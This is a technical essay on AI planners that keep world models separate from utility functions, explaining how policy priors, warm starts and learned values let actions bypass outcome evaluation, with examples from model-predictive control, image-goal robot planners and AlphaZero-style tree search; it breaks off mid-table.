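# Planners that separate world models from utility, and how actions come to bypass outcome evaluation

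## What it means to separate a world model from a utility function

A planner is a system that chooses an action by predicting what each option would lead to. It makes these predictions with a world model, which contains its beliefs about the consequences of its actions. It compares the predicted outcomes with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. Robot controllers and game-playing programs have this structure, as do many proposals for more general AI agents. Philosophers and economists have long used the same division to describe how a person ought to choose under uncertainty.

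Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses a delivery drone to show why both the world model and the utility function matter. The same drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. But even a drone with a friendly goal is unsafe if its map marks a stretch of highway as the customer's address, because it will set the pizza down in traffic. If an engineer can access the two parts separately, they can fix a bad goal by changing only the utility function, or a wrong map by changing only the world model.

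Planners used in practice seldom separate the two parts so cleanly. Predicting every outcome of every action usually takes too much computation, so engineers add learned shortcuts, such as a network that suggests promising actions or one that estimates how well a situation will turn out. Such a shortcut can create a bypass path, a route by which the agent's knowledge influences its choice of action without anything having scored what that action would bring about. Saying exactly what the path bypasses requires a description of the planner without shortcuts.

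### The ideal planner

Let P(o|a) be the probability that the world model assigns to outcome o if the agent takes action a, and let U(o) be the utility of that outcome. The ideal planner gives each action the score

v(a) = Σₒ P(o|a) · U(o)

and takes the action with the highest score. The sum runs over all possible outcomes, so v(a) is the utility the agent should expect on average from a. Predicting outcomes with the world model and scoring them with the current utility function is outcome evaluation, and the ideal planner does nothing else.

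The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, getting wet has a utility of 0, and walking dry with free hands has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the forecast stays the same but the utilities change to 4, 2 and 8, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. The outcomes are ranked the same way in both versions, and only the gaps between their utilities differ. However, multiplying every utility by the same positive constant, or adding the same amount to each, never changes the ideal planner's choice.

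Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret P(o|a). The evidential reading treats it as an ordinary conditional probability, so an action can score well merely because it is a sign of good conditions already in place. The causal reading counts only what the action would bring about. A planner's world model fits the causal reading because it predicts what follows from an action.

Separating a world model from a utility function requires more than having beliefs and utilities together determine the ideal planner's choice. It also restricts how each of them affects that choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes as standard, though contested, the view that an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine what it chooses, but an agent that often bypasses outcome evaluation could fit that description too. Another encyclopedia's article, also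 titled *Decision Theory*, comes closer to describing separation. It calls a decision problem well formed when the value of a consequence does not depend on the act or state that produced it, when the description of each consequence covers everything the agent cares about, when acts and states have value only as means, and when the agent does not believe it has causal influence over which state obtains. Under these conditions, goals affect the decision only through desires for consequences, and beliefs affect it only through uncertainty about the state of the world.

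A machine meets the separation condition if, given the scores v (one for each available action), its action carries no further information about its beliefs. This allows some randomness. A planner can pick actions with probabilities that rise with their scores, or toss a coin to break a tie. But a planner that breaks ties by going wherever it has more data violates the condition, because its choice reveals something about its beliefs that the scores don't.

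Separating a world model from a utility function is meaningful only if utility attaches to outcomes. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) tests whether language models act on the probabilities they report. It requires that utility not depend on the observation x, because otherwise one could rationalise any behaviour by assigning utility 1 to whatever the agent does on seeing x and 0 to everything else.

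Their own test resembles the separation condition, but it holds the reported belief fixed instead of the scores. It then checks whether the action still helps to predict the true state of the world. All sixteen pairings of model and task failed this test across four medical diagnosis tasks. The failure was small for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. Knowing its action as well as its reported probability cut the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5% on average, compared with 15% for Llama-4 Scout. These figures do not measure bypasses directly, because a failure may only mean that the report left something out.

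### Two graphs

A causal influence diagram makes the condition easier to apply. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a graph of arrows, without cycles, that has three kinds of node. Chance nodes stand for facts about the world, decision nodes for choices, and utility nodes for the quantities the agent maximises. (The term "chance node" is from the earlier *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019); *Agent Incentives* uses "structure node".) Arrows stand for causal influence, and an arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it chooses. In one example, the decision is which posts to show a user, the user's opinions are a chance node, and clicks are the utility node. A path runs from posts through opinions to clicks, so a system that maximises clicks may have an incentive to change the user's opinions.

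Everitt and his coauthors built these diagrams to describe an agent's environment and the incentives it creates, with the agent itself represented as a single choice. Using the diagrams to describe an agent's internals means adapting them, and they fit imperfectly. In the original definition, no arrow leaves a utility node, but inside a planner the scores must influence the action. A decision node also has no fixed rule until the agent adopts a policy. Adopting one turns the diagram into an ordinary causal model, and the wiring diagram of a finished planner corresponds to that model.

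A separated planner can be drawn as a graph whose four nodes are beliefs, utility function, scores and action. One arrow runs from beliefs to scores, one from the utility function to scores, and one from scores to action. A planner with a bypass has the same arrows plus one directly from beliefs to action.

The standard rule for reading such graphs, d-separation, determines which variables become independent once others are known. A chain X → W → Y stops transmitting information when W is known. In the separated planner the only open route from beliefs to action is a chain through the scores, so fixing the scores cuts it and the separation condition holds. The extra arrow is a route with nothing in the middle to hold fixed. (Knowing the scores does make beliefs and utilities informative about each other, since a high score from a modest utility implies a high probability. This does no harm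 as long as the utility function, too, acts only through the scores.)

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to describing an agent's internals by adding nodes for mechanisms, including the agent's decision rule and the rule by which events produce utility. Its example is a mouse on ice choosing between two squares. The mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If the cheese becomes more likely to be on the left and the mouse learns this, its decision rule changes. The paper defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A frozen policy from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) generally doesn't meet this definition on its own, since only retraining would change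 it, but the policy and its training process together do. An ideal planner needs no retraining, because it recomputes its scores from its current beliefs and utilities.

The essay *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes an agent and its surroundings with four types of object (actions, observations, environment states and internal states) and four maps between them, one of which leads from the agent's internal state to its action. It calls components consequential if they depend on the consequences of action, and structural if they depend on the agent's own structure. Utility over outcomes is consequential. The separation of world model from utility function is structural because it concerns the map from internal state to action, so knowing which outcomes an agent values is not enough to determine whether the agent has this separation.

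Behaviour alone will seldom settle the question either. The essay considers a weak-willed person who plans in some states of mind and acts from habit in others. One can describe this person as maximising a single utility function that assigns value to states of the environment when the person plans, and to actions when the person acts from habit. Any action that bypasses outcome evaluation can be redescribed in this way as a preference for the action itself, so the requirement that actions have value only as means cannot be dropped.

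### Two doors

Door L leads to coffee with probability 0.8, and door R leads to tea with probability 0.9. Otherwise, each door leads to an empty room, which is worth 0. If coffee is worth 1 and tea 0.5, L has an expected utility of 0.80 and R has 0.45, so the ideal planner chooses L. If the two drinks' utilities are swapped, L's expected utility falls to 0.40 and R's rises to 0.90, so the planner switches to R at once, without any new experience of the doors.

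A second agent has the same world model and utilities, plus a policy prior, which is a learned network's probabilities over actions, available before any planning. After a long history of coffee, the prior is 0.9 for L and 0.1 for R. The agent adds 0.7 times each action's prior to that action's score and takes the action with the larger total.

| Utilities | Score of L | Score of R | L with prior | R with prior |
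|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee 1, tea 0.5, empty room 0 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.43 | 0.52 |
| Coffee 0.5, tea 1, empty room 0 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Everything 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 0.57 |

Under the original utilities the two agents behave identically. After the swap the second agent still goes left, with totals of 1.03 for L and 0.97 for R, although its world model and utility function together favour R by a wide margin. It stays at L only if the weight is above 0.625, so the swap would not reveal the same bypass in an agent with a weight of 0.5. The result also depends on the scale of the utilities. Multiplying the swapped utilities by ten should change nothing, but the totals become 4.63 for L and 9.07 for R, so the agent goes right.

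The separation condition gives an experimenter three checks to run on an agent like this. One is to vary the beliefs while holding the scores fixed. Suppose L now leads to coffee with probability 0.6 and to tea with probability 0.4, while R leads to coffee with probability 0.45 and otherwise to the empty room. Under the original utilities the scores are still 0.80 and 0.45, so an ideal planner must still go left. If the second agent's prior responds to the new situation and shifts to 0.2 on L and 0.8 on R, its totals are 0.94 and 1.01, and it goes right. This check would not detect a prior that stayed at 0.9 and 0.1 whatever the situation.

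Another check is to give coffee, tea and the empty room the same utility. A planner that evaluates outcomes then gives every action the same score, so its beliefs should not affect its choice. The empty room has to be included because if it has utility 0 and both drinks have utility 1, R scores 0.9 against 0.8 and the planner has a good reason to prefer it. When all three utilities are equal, the second agent goes left, with scores of 1.13 for left and 0.57 for right. A correct planner that breaks every tie by going left would make the same choice, so the experimenter must also vary what the agent has learned and see whether its choice changes.

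Some agents fail the constant-utility check by design. Levine presents active inference, an account of agency from neuroscience, alongside the utility maximiser. An active inference agent has a goal distribution over observations instead of a utility function, and it scores a policy partly by how much information it expects the policy to yield. Even if it prefers all observations equally, it still seeks out the informative ones. People may do something similar. *Agency and goal-directed choice* (Liljeholm, 2021) reviews a brain-imaging experiment in which volunteers chose between gambling environments. A model that treated the difference between the options' outcomes as a reward in itself predicted their choices better than models sensitive only to money. Whether this counts as bypassing the utility function or as a preference for control depends on what the utility function is allowed to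 include.

Swapping the utilities is probably the most practical check, because it doesn't require access to the agent's beliefs. It is the simplest reward-change test, and psychologists use a related test, outcome devaluation, to tell goal-directed action from habit. Failing is strong evidence of a bypass, but the agent with a weight of 0.5 shows that passing is weaker evidence of separation.

### Reading, replacing and auditing a goal

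A separated planner keeps its goal in one place, where an engineer can read it and can expect that replacing it will redirect the agent. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) lists this retargetability among the dimensions along which agents differ, and the agent with the prior has lost some of it.

Auditing gains the most from this separation. Levine notes that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a world model with a utility function, so behaviour alone does not reveal the goal. Once the utility function is known, however, much of the world model can be recovered from behaviour. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that in simple decision problems, if an agent responds almost optimally to a broad family of changes in its environment, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. One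 recovers this model by varying a probability and noting where the agent's preferred action changes.

To apply this to the doors under the original utilities, an auditor would lower the probability of coffee behind L until the agent switched to R. The ideal planner switches at 0.45, which reveals R's score and hence the planner's belief of 0.9 that tea is behind R. The agent with the prior never switches, even when L certainly leads to an empty room (0.63 against 0.52), so the auditor would wrongly infer that it expects nothing from R. The theorem does not cover agents whose choices are this far from optimal, but an auditor may not know in advance that the agent is one of them.

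Separation also helps with diagnosis. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a wrong belief, a bad preference and a failure to turn either into action can look alike from outside but need different repairs. They studied OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid with a key and a locked door. They decoded its beliefs with probes on its activations and estimated its preferences by fitting a value function to its choices. Their belief-action gap measures how much lower the expected value of the chosen move is than that of the best move, given the decoded belief. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. By these measures, reasoning improved the step from belief to action, even though the decoded beliefs became less certain.

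The figures need some care because the values fitted before reasoning predicted only 29% of unseen moves, little better than guessing among four. Nobody built gpt-oss-20b with a separate world model and utility function, so researchers have to estimate both, and each estimate adds error. A planner built with the two separated would remove the need to estimate them, though researchers can reasonably dispute whether that is worth giving up shortcuts.

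### Four ways separation fails

Separation fails most plainly when beliefs influence action directly, which is the extra arrow in the graph. The prior with its weight of 0.7 is one case. Another is among Yamin and colleagues' examples of near-rational choice: an agent that trades expected utility against departure from a default policy. In the simplest version, its probability of taking an action is proportional to the action's default probability times the exponential of its score. The separation condition still holds if a designer fixes the default without reference to anything the agent has learned, because the default then contains no information about the agent's beliefs. The condition fails if the default comes from a trained network, because that default contains a lot of information about them.

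An action can also lose without being scored. Suppose that, to save time, the planner evaluates only doors with a prior above 0.2. Its candidate set, the actions it evaluates, then contains only L. After the swap, the planner chooses L, which scores 0.40, even though R would have scored 0.90. Every score the planner computed is correct, so an inspector who looked only at the scores would find no fault.

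Other agents store a score for each action instead of predicting its outcome. An agent that has stored 0.80 for L and 0.45 for R can act quickly, but it keeps choosing L after the swap until new experience overwrites those scores. A score also mixes beliefs with preferences, so 0.80 alone could mean either a probable coffee or a certain drink that the agent values slightly less. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes utility from action value: utility describes how an agent values outcomes, while action value describes how it evaluates actions given their possible consequences, and action value can change while preferences stay the same.

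Liljeholm makes a similar complaint about theories of human choice. To a person who is equally hungry and thirsty, an action that yields food and one that yields water have the same value. After a large meal, water becomes more valuable than food, but a person who had stored only the actions' values could not tell which action yields water.

The remaining failure occurs before scoring, when the goal has already shaped the world model. Suppose that only coffee had any value during training. A model that predicted only "coffee" or "no coffee" would have served the agent as well as a more detailed one, since tea and an empty room were worth the same. If tea is then given a utility of 1, the agent has no prediction of tea to score. In the graph, this failure is an arrow from the utility function to beliefs. The separation condition as stated does not detect it, because the action still depends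 on beliefs only through the scores. Making utility constant does not detect it either. Changing the utilities detects it only if the change involves a distinction the model has dropped. For example, if the experimenter had only made coffee repellent, the agent would have avoided door L, just as an ideal planner would.

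## Model-predictive control: planning from a model and a cost alone

Model-predictive control (MPC) is probably the widely used planner closest to the ideal. The controller plans a short sequence of actions in a model, executes the first one, observes what happened and plans again. The method dates from the 1970s and needs no learned policy or value estimate. In its simplest form, the controller evaluates an action only by the predicted cost of the plans that begin with it.

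For a candidate sequence of H actions, a₀ to a_{H−1}, the model predicts the states x₁ to x_H, and the controller computes

J = ℓ(x₀, a₀) + ℓ(x₁, a₁) + … + ℓ(x_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) + F(x_H)

Here ℓ is the running cost of each step, H is the planning horizon, and F is an optional terminal cost that represents the cost of everything after the horizon. Cost is negative utility, so the controller looks for the sequence with the lowest J, or the lowest average J if the model is probabilistic. It can rarely try every sequence, and the two methods below differ in how they search.

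### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method starts with a broad guess about which sequences are good and narrows it. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, used it in PlaNet, an agent that learns a model from camera images of simulated robots. At each step PlaNet does the following:

1. Estimate the current state from the images so far.
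2. Give each of the next 12 actions a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Draw 1,000 action sequences from these distributions, roll each one out in the model and add up the predicted rewards.
4. Keep the best 100 sequences and refit the distributions to them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been ten rounds, then execute the mean of the first action's distribution.

The agent's beliefs about consequences enter only in step 3, where they determine the scores. The refit uses only the ranking of those scores, so multiplying every reward by ten does not change the refit. The agent with the policy prior in the two-door example was sensitive to the scale of rewards.

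PlaNet departs from the ideal planner in two ways. First, it rolls out one sampled future per sequence instead of averaging over many, so a risky sequence can reach the best 100 by luck. Hafner and colleagues found one rollout sufficient and preferred to use the computation to evaluate more sequences. Second, it executes an average of good plans without scoring that average. If half of the best plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average runs into it. Repeated refitting will often settle on one side before PlaNet acts, but the algorithm does not check that it has.

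### Model predictive path integral control

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) keeps all the samples and weights them by cost. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, derive it from a question about distributions. Let S(V) be the cost of the states that follow from a control sequence V, and let p(V) be a base distribution over sequences, usually random noise around zero control. Which distribution has the lowest expected cost, if departing from p also costs something? The answer is

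q*(V) = (1/η) · exp(−S(V)/λ) · p(V)

where η makes the probabilities sum to one and λ sets the price of departing from p. The controller cannot sample from q* directly. It draws sequences around its current plan, weights each by exp(−S(V)/λ), corrects for having sampled around the plan instead of from p, and takes the weighted average as its new plan.

Suppose three sequences drawn from p have costs of 1, 2 and 4 and begin by steering −10°, 0° and 20°. With λ = 1, their weights are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, and the averaged steering command is about −6.4°. With λ = 0.1, the lowest-cost sequence gets nearly all the weight and the command is −10°. Multiplying every cost by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten, so MPPI, unlike the cross-entropy method, is sensitive to the scale of the costs.

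The base distribution has the same role as the default policy in Yamin and colleagues' example of near-rational choice. A default of noise around zero control does not let actions bypass outcome evaluation.

Williams and colleagues used MPPI, running at 40 updates a second, to drive a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track for more than 1,700 laps. MPPI needs no derivatives of the cost, so an engineer can write "stay on the track" directly into the cost function as a jump in cost where the track ends.

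### Replacing the cost

Both methods recompute every score each time they plan, so a new cost function changes their behaviour at the next plan. In the two-door example, an MPC agent whose model predicts both drinks would switch to R as soon as someone swapped the drinks' values. How easily an engineer can make such a swap depends on where the cost function comes from.

In PETS, the engineer supplies the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) builds this planner from an ensemble of five neural networks, each fitted to its own resampling of the data. Each network predicts a spread of next states, which represents noise in the world, while disagreement between the networks represents a lack of data. To score a sequence of actions, PETS sends a set of simulated particles through the networks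 and averages their rewards, which is closer to the ideal planner's expectation than PlaNet's single rollout. It searches for high-scoring sequences with the cross-entropy method. On a simulated running robot, PETS needed an eighth as much data as a leading model-free algorithm (one that learns to act without a model) and 1/125 as much as another.

Chua and colleagues point out that the dynamics model does not depend on the reward, so it can be reused for new tasks in the same environment. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) describes PETS's need to be given the true reward function as a limitation. For separating the world model from utility, this is an advantage, because replacing that function is enough to change the goal. PlaNet instead learns to predict reward from experience, so its goal is inside a trained network. A later section describes how PlaNet performs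 when the reward changes.

More recent planners take their goal from a photograph and use joint-embedding world models, which predict an abstract representation of the next camera image instead of its pixels. *VJEPA* (2026) traces the idea to Yann LeCun's proposal for agents that plan without reconstructing images or modelling reward explicitly. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) applied it to a robot arm in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained the action-conditioned model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot video, with no labels for task, reward or success. The cost of a plan is the distance between the representation the model predicts it will lead to and the representation of the goal image.

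In the pick-and-place trials, the goal changes twice during each run. The arm plans for four steps toward an image of the object in its gripper, then ten toward an image of the object near its destination, then four toward an image of the object in place. It switches to each new goal without retraining.

The utility function depends on the encoder as well as the photograph, because the distance is measured between the representations that the encoder produces from images. The world model also predicts in these representations, so replacing the encoder would change both the world model and what counts as close to the goal. A photograph also shows things nobody cares about, such as the position of the arm, and the cost includes them unless the encoder happens to discard them.

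### How well image-goal planners work

V-JEPA 2-AC reached the target position in every trial, in two laboratories that do not appear in its training data. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it completed pick-and-place tasks with the cup in 80% of trials and with the box in 65%. These averages come from ten trials per laboratory. Each action took 16 seconds to plan on one graphics card. Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per action even with a tenth as many samples, and never completed a pick-and-place task.

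In the newest large result, *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) gave the planner only a picture of the final state, without intermediate images or a learned policy to suggest actions. They trained models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. The largest model succeeded in 67% of trials at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at pick-and-place, with 30 trials per task. π0.5, a policy that maps images and a text instruction directly to actions, succeeded in 5%, 0% and 53%. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5 does badly at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in its training data, a problem that doesn't affect a planner whose goal is an image.

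| Planner | Horizon | Sequences per round | Rounds | Predicted steps per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | 12 | 1,000 | 10 | 120,000 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 1 | 800 | 10 | 8,000 |
| Cosmos | 1 | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| RoboJEPA, first plan | 5 | 4,096 | 15 | 307,200 |
| RoboJEPA, later plans | 5 | 4,096 | 10 | 204,800 |

RoboJEPA computes its predictions in several seconds by spreading them over a cluster of graphics cards. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts only one action ahead, and the intermediate images make up for that because a person has already worked out that the arm must grasp the object before moving it. This may explain much of the gap between 27% and V-JEPA 2-AC's 65% to 80% at pick-and-place, though the two studies also differ in their objects, cameras and scoring.

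Success rates are higher in simulation. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained their model's representations to indicate which action caused each change and to match the robot's physical state. Planning with this model succeeded in 100% of trials on TwoRoom, 98% on PushT and 87% on OGBench-Cube, all standard benchmarks.

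### The price of a long horizon

The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps planned. In Mountain Car, a classic reinforcement learning exercise, an underpowered car in a valley has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and at each step it can push left, push right or coast. There are 3¹² = 531,441 possible sequences of 12 steps, and PlaNet's 10,000 samples per decision would amount to about 2% of them. With 15 steps there are 14 million sequences, and with 80 steps about 1.5 × 10³⁸. Holding each action for several steps, as PlaNet does for two to eight, reduces the number. But even if the car could change its action only every fourth step, there would be 3.5 billion possible sequences over 80 steps.

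The cross-entropy method can find good plans without trying them all if partly good plans score better than bad ones. In van Seijen and colleagues' variant of Mountain Car, they don't, because the car gets a reward only at two end states, one at the top of the hill and one at rest at the bottom. Reaching either takes 80 to 120 steps. If no candidate reaches an end state within the horizon, all of them should score the same, so refitting to the top-scoring candidates would not move the search toward better plans.

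PlaNet could not solve a version of this task with continuous actions. Van Seijen and colleagues think the long horizon is the most likely reason, since the sparse-reward tasks that PlaNet had solved, such as moving a simulated arm to a target, take only 10 to 15 steps. They did not isolate the cause, and PlaNet may also have found too little reward during training to learn where the reward was.

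A better model would not always improve the planner's performance. Hafner and colleagues also ran the same search with the true simulator in place of the learned model, which removes prediction error. On a task that requires spinning an object with a finger, this scored 825, while D4PG, a model-free algorithm, scored 985 after 100,000 training episodes. On the other five tasks, planning with the simulator roughly matched D4PG or beat it. So on at least one task, the search, with its 12-action horizon, limited the planner's performance.

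With a learned model, errors also accumulate over a long rollout. Zholus and colleagues had a simulated arm reach around a kitchen appliance, which requires moving away from the goal first. When they had trained their models on rollouts of only two steps, larger models often did worse than smaller ones. After they lengthened the training rollouts to ten steps, performance rose predictably with computation, although models with fewer than 300 million parameters still left the arm stuck on the wrong side of the appliance. (A planner that searches hard can also find plans that exploit the model's errors, which matters for the later question of whether to remove shortcuts.)

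### Starting from the previous plan

The oldest shortcut is the warm start, in which the controller shifts its last plan forward one step and searches around it, since most of that plan is still relevant. RoboJEPA does this, so it needs 15 rounds for its first plan but only 10 for later ones.

Starting the search from the last plan saves computation, but it also makes the agent's action depend on its history. For example, a robot can pass a table on either side, and its plan is a single number, negative for left and positive for right. The last plan was −1, and the planner samples around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. The goal then changes so that passing on the right is better. Only samples more than 3.3 standard deviations above the mean are on the right, about one in 2,300. A round of 1,000 samples will usually contain none, and a single one would barely move the mean of the best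 100, so the robot keeps going left. A planner that started from 0 with a standard deviation of 1 would put about half its samples on each side.

Two robots with the same beliefs and costs can therefore act differently because they previously had different goals. This is a bypass under the separation condition, since the old plan carries old beliefs and goals into the present choice. The bypass is mild, because the planner still scores the plans around its old route and only fails to score the alternative.

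PlaNet avoids the problem by resetting its distributions at every step, which Hafner and colleagues did to escape local optima. RoboJEPA keeps the old mean but resets the spread. In MPPI, the correction for where the samples came from would cancel the old plan's influence with infinitely many samples, but may not with a few thousand. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) starts each search from a mixture of the previous plan and a learned policy's suggestion, and a coefficient sets how much of the previous plan is kept. A simple precaution for any of these planners is to discard the old plan whenever the goal changes, which in RoboJEPA would require five extra rounds of search.

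### Costs and constraints that stand in for the future

Some controllers have no terminal cost. The MPPI car in *Aggressive Deep Driving* (2017) has only a running cost, which is probably enough on a track because the effects of good or bad driving appear within a second or two. When the effects take longer to appear, the engineer has to give the planner some information about what lies past the horizon.

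A robot starts at position 5 in a corridor numbered 0 to 10. It can move one position per step and incurs a cost of 1 per step until it reaches a target at 0. With a horizon of two steps, every plan has a cost of 2, so the costs give no basis for choosing a plan that moves toward the target. Adding the terminal cost F(x) = x, the number of steps remaining to the target, solves this. Moving two steps left now has a total cost of 2 + 3 = 5, while moving two steps right has a total cost of 2 + 7 = 9.

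If the engineer then moves the target to 10 but forgets to change F, the running costs still tie and the robot still goes left, away from its target. F contains the old goal and a belief that each step covers one position. If someone locks a door at position 3, F will keep drawing the robot toward it even if the robot's map is up to date. A hand-designed terminal cost contains the engineer's beliefs, not the agent's, so it does not breach the separation condition the way a trained network would. But it still replaces predicted outcomes with a number someone worked out earlier.

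The standard theorem in control theory for when this is safe assumes that the model is exact and that every plan is required to end in a terminal region around the target. It also assumes that a simple backup controller exists for that region. This controller must obey all the constraints, keep the system in the region, and lower the terminal cost F at every step by at least that step's running cost.

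The proof uses a warm start. After executing the first action of a plan with cost J, the controller can keep the rest of the plan and append one action from the backup controller. The new plan no longer includes the executed action's running cost, and the appended action's running cost is at most the amount by which it reduces F. The new plan therefore has cost at most J minus the running cost of the executed action. By induction, a valid plan always exists, and the total cost over the whole run never exceeds the cost of the first plan. If the running cost is positive everywhere except at the target, the system settles there.

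The theorem does not guarantee the best route. Its guarantee holds for a controller that never accepts a plan worse than its shifted old one, even if the controller passes the table on the longer side. To guarantee the best route, F would have to equal the true lowest cost of finishing from each state, and then a perfect search with a horizon of one step would choose as well as one that looked ahead forever. The theorem also ties F to one running cost, so an engineer who changes the goal has to design a new F and check the conditions again. Those conditions are hard to check for a model that predicts representations of camera images.

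Constraints on actions need the same care. Assran and colleagues limited each movement of the arm to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in the training data. Zholus and colleagues kept the gripper's orientation fixed, so their planner will never find a plan that requires turning the wrist, however well it would score. An engineer made this exclusion explicitly and can undo it.

Researchers can design F by hand for corridors and for systems with simple equations, but for a walking humanoid they usually have a network learn it. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) describes how the TD-MPC family of planners scores a short rollout by adding its predicted rewards to a learned value for its last state. A learned policy proposes some of the action sequences. Spieler and Behnke calculate that TD-MPC2, one of these planners, needs 9,216 predicted steps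 per decision to look only three steps ahead, while their own method, which relies more on the learned policy, needs 15.

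## Learned policy priors in tree search

Model-predictive controllers can sample action sequences almost at random because they can usually identify the promising ones early from the objective function. A Go player starts with 361 legal moves and learns the result some 200 moves later, so random sampling would find almost nothing useful. DeepMind's 2016 Go program, AlphaGo, addressed this with a neural network that picks out plausible moves before any search. Two successors kept this design. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone, and MuZero also learns its own model of the game.

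All three programs choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible futures one position at a time. The network's policy prior influences which positions are added, and it lets actions bypass outcome evaluation unless the search results come to outweigh it.

### One simulation

The root of the tree is the current position. For every action a at every position in the tree, the program stores the prior p(a), the number of visits n(a) and the average value Q(a) of the simulations that went through a. Values run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, set out the standard algorithm, in which each simulation has four steps:

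1. Select. Starting at the root, keep taking the action with the highest total Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)), until the path reaches a finished game or a position outside the tree. Here N is the number of visits to all actions at the position, and c is a constant.
2. Expand. Add the new position to the tree, with n(a) = 0 and Q(a) = 0 for each of its actions.
3. Evaluate. Run the network on the new position to get a prior over its actions and an estimate of its value. If the game is over, use the result instead.
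4. Back up. Carry the value back along the path to the root, add one to each n(a) and update each Q(a), reversing the sign wherever the opponent was to move.

When the simulation budget runs out, the program plays the action with the most visits. During training, it often samples each action in proportion to its visit count instead.

Q(a) is the part of the total that comes from looking ahead, although most of the values it averages are network estimates, not final results. The other term is a bonus for actions that the prior favours and the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as the search tries an action and grows slowly while the search tries others. In *MuZero Intuition* (2020), Julian Schrittwieser, one of MuZero's creators, compares the prior to a human player's first guess after a quick glance at the board.

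### What the visit counts approximate

DeepMind found the selection rule by trial and error. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) later explained what the rule computes.

Frankston and Howard give a short version of the argument. Let y(a) = n(a)/N be an action's share of the visits. If one ignores the "1 +" in the denominator, the bonus equals (c/√N) · p(a)/y(a). Each simulation goes to the action with the highest total, and the visit lowers that action's bonus, so over many simulations the totals draw level. Call the common level α and write λ_N for c/√N. Then Q(a) + λ_N · p(a)/y(a) = α for every action, and solving for y gives

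y(a) = λ_N · p(a) / (α − Q(a))

with α set so that the shares add up to one. Grill and colleagues showed that this y is the policy that maximises

Σₐ y(a) · Q(a) − λ_N · KL(p, y)

where KL(p, y) = Σₐ p(a) · log(p(a)/y(a)) measures how far y has moved from the prior. Their exact version of the price is λ_N = c√N/(k + N) for k actions.

AlphaZero's search, like MPPI, trades expected value against departure from a default policy. MPPI measures that departure with the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction, which is why its formula has an exponential. A more important difference for separating the world model from utility is that AlphaZero's default is a trained network rather than random noise.

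Since λ_N shrinks roughly as 1/√N, the prior's pull fades as the search goes on. With two actions one can say exactly how fast. At equal shares, α − Q(a) = 2λ_N · p(a) for both actions, and subtracting one equation from the other shows that the better action gets more visits only if

gap in value > 2λ_N × gap in prior

The agent in the two-door example that added 0.7 times the prior to each score used this decision rule, with 0.7 in place of 2λ_N. If c is 1.25, the weight 2λ_N is 0.34 after 50 simulations, 0.088 after 800 and 0.008 after 100,000. After the swap of coffee and tea, that agent kept going left as long as its weight was above 0.625. According to the formula, a tree search with the same prior and accurate values for both doors would switch doors after 12 simulations.

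The prior still influences the choice when values tie. If every action has the same Q, then α − Q is the same for all of them, and the shares add up to one only if it equals λ_N. The λ_N terms cancel, so y = p at any search budget. An AlphaZero-style planner therefore fails the constant-utility check, because it follows its prior among actions it values equally. This loses nothing by the planner's own values. But two actions can also tie because the network fails to distinguish their consequences, and then the prior settles a choice that better evaluation would have settled differently.

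### The wait for a first visit

Suppose c is 1.25, the prior puts 0.999 on action A and 0.001 on action B, and their true values are 0.5 and 0.9. If the search had both true values, even this lopsided prior would do little to keep it from favoring B. B can get a sizeable share only if α is barely above 0.9, so A's share is close to λ_N × 0.999/0.4 and B gets the rest.

| Simulations N | λ_N = 1.25√N/(2 + N) | Share of A | Share of B |
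|---|---|---|---|
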